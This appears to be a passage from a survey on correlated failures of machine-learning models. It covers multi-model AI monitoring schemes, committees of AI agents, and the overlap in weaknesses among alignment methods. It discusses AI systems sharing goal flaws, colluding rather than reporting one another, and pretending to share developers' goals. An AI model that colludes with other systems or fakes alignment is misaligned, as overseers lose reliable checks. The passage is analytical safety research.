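The measurements so far concern existing systems. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies theoretically whether training can produce k classifiers that rarely all fail on the same person, when k firms each need an accurate classifier and only one dataset exists. Its example is someone who applies to several banks for a loan and should not be rejected by all of them for the same mistaken reason.

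A model's failure can come from its random seed or from its training sample. If many other seeds would have given the right answer on the same data, the failure comes from the seed, and training again with a new seed helps. If the data mislead or omit something, so that most seeds fail, the failure comes from the sample. The copies of BERT in the section on fine-tuning showed both kinds of failure. Their accuracy varied widely on some kinds of sentence, but every copy failed on passive ones.

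Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, only more data can reduce failures of the second kind. For example, a classifier might need to treat a group that makes up 1% of the population differently from everyone else. With 100 random training examples, there is a 37% chance that none come from this group, in which case all k classifiers can fail on its members. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 460 examples, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 230 more. The extra data needed therefore grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the joint failure rate the firms will tolerate.

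Cohen and colleagues prove that, when failures depend on the random seed, rerunning a replicable learning algorithm with new seeds helps. Such an algorithm usually returns exactly the same classifier from two different samples if the seed stays the same. The seed therefore determines most of the errors, so classifiers trained with different seeds fail almost independently, and the chance that all k fail on a given input shrinks exponentially as k grows. Because replicability is hard to achieve, Cohen and colleagues recommend relying on it only if the developer needs it anyway. They also consider splitting the data so that each classifier learns from its own part.

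These proofs assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training data. After a shift, the missing 1% can become half of all inputs, and the theory offers no way to prepare for that. It does support the conclusion from the section on shortcuts that retraining with a new seed can't help if the training photographs never show an animal outside its usual surroundings.

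### Two views of AI systems that check one another

The same questions arise for proposals to have many AI systems monitor one another for mistakes or misconduct. Supporters argue that because developers use different data, training methods and instructions, a flaw in one system should be absent from some of the others. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a scheme of this type for approving automated actions on computer infrastructure. The scheme requires AI validators from different model families and chooses them partly by how correlated their past failures are. The paper acknowledges that different families may still share causes of error.

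Several results support using AI systems as backups for one another. Separately pretrained reward models made better ensembles than those from one checkpoint (section on reward models), and Grok 4 improved a group's forecasts because its own differed from the others (section on language models). Voting reduced the average number of failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment. For almost every one of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

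Others expect similar training to remove this variety. They argue that training a leading AI system is so expensive that most organisations will license or adapt an existing one, and those that train their own will copy a method known to work. Developers will also use existing systems to help build new ones, which could pass on their properties. Systems would then tend to be alike in whether they pursue what people want, so if one failed to do so, the others probably would too and could not be relied on to catch it. Similar systems might also find it easier to act together.

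Similar algorithms may still learn different things, because developers fine-tune them on different data for different tasks. But fine-tuning a very general system may only bring out an ability it already has, without changing what it aims at. The evidence in the earlier sections doesn't settle this. Fine-tuned copies of BERT behaved very differently on some sentences, but networks from one checkpoint still shared most of their errors.

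There are reasons to doubt that using a variety of models will help. Image classifiers share shortcuts, most of the reward models overrated list-style answers, and AI agents made the circle mistake in three programming languages. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model give almost identical judgments and that committees of different models still make substantially correlated errors. The strength of the correlation can differ between good and bad cases, so a user who checks reviewers mainly on good work may misjudge how independent they are when the work is bad.

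Most of these results concern ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong statute or a faulty program, where someone can look up the right answer. The pessimistic argument is mainly about flaws in the systems' goals, and none of the experiments above measured whether several systems share such a flaw. Evidence that models disagree about Colombian law is therefore weak evidence that they would report one another's misconduct.

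Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, address that part of the question for training methods instead of models. Developers often plan to combine several safety methods so that one works if another fails. To illustrate the appeal, Dung and Mai consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, and if they are perfectly correlated, the rate stays at 10%. In the common-cause model, even a β of 0.01 would put the rate at about one in a thousand, roughly ten million times the rate under independence.

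They then judged which of seven methods would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a system that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three methods that fit easily into current practice were vulnerable to almost all the same conditions: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, complemented each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and change the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty.

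Debate and representation engineering were both vulnerable to only one condition, in which a system behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai rated six of the seven methods as vulnerable to it. The exception was a proposal to build AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, which they expect to be expensive and less capable. The ratings are their own judgements, which they call exploratory, and two methods that are vulnerable to the same condition need not fail on the same occasion. If the ratings are right, though, combining methods protects least against failures that appear only on unfamiliar inputs.
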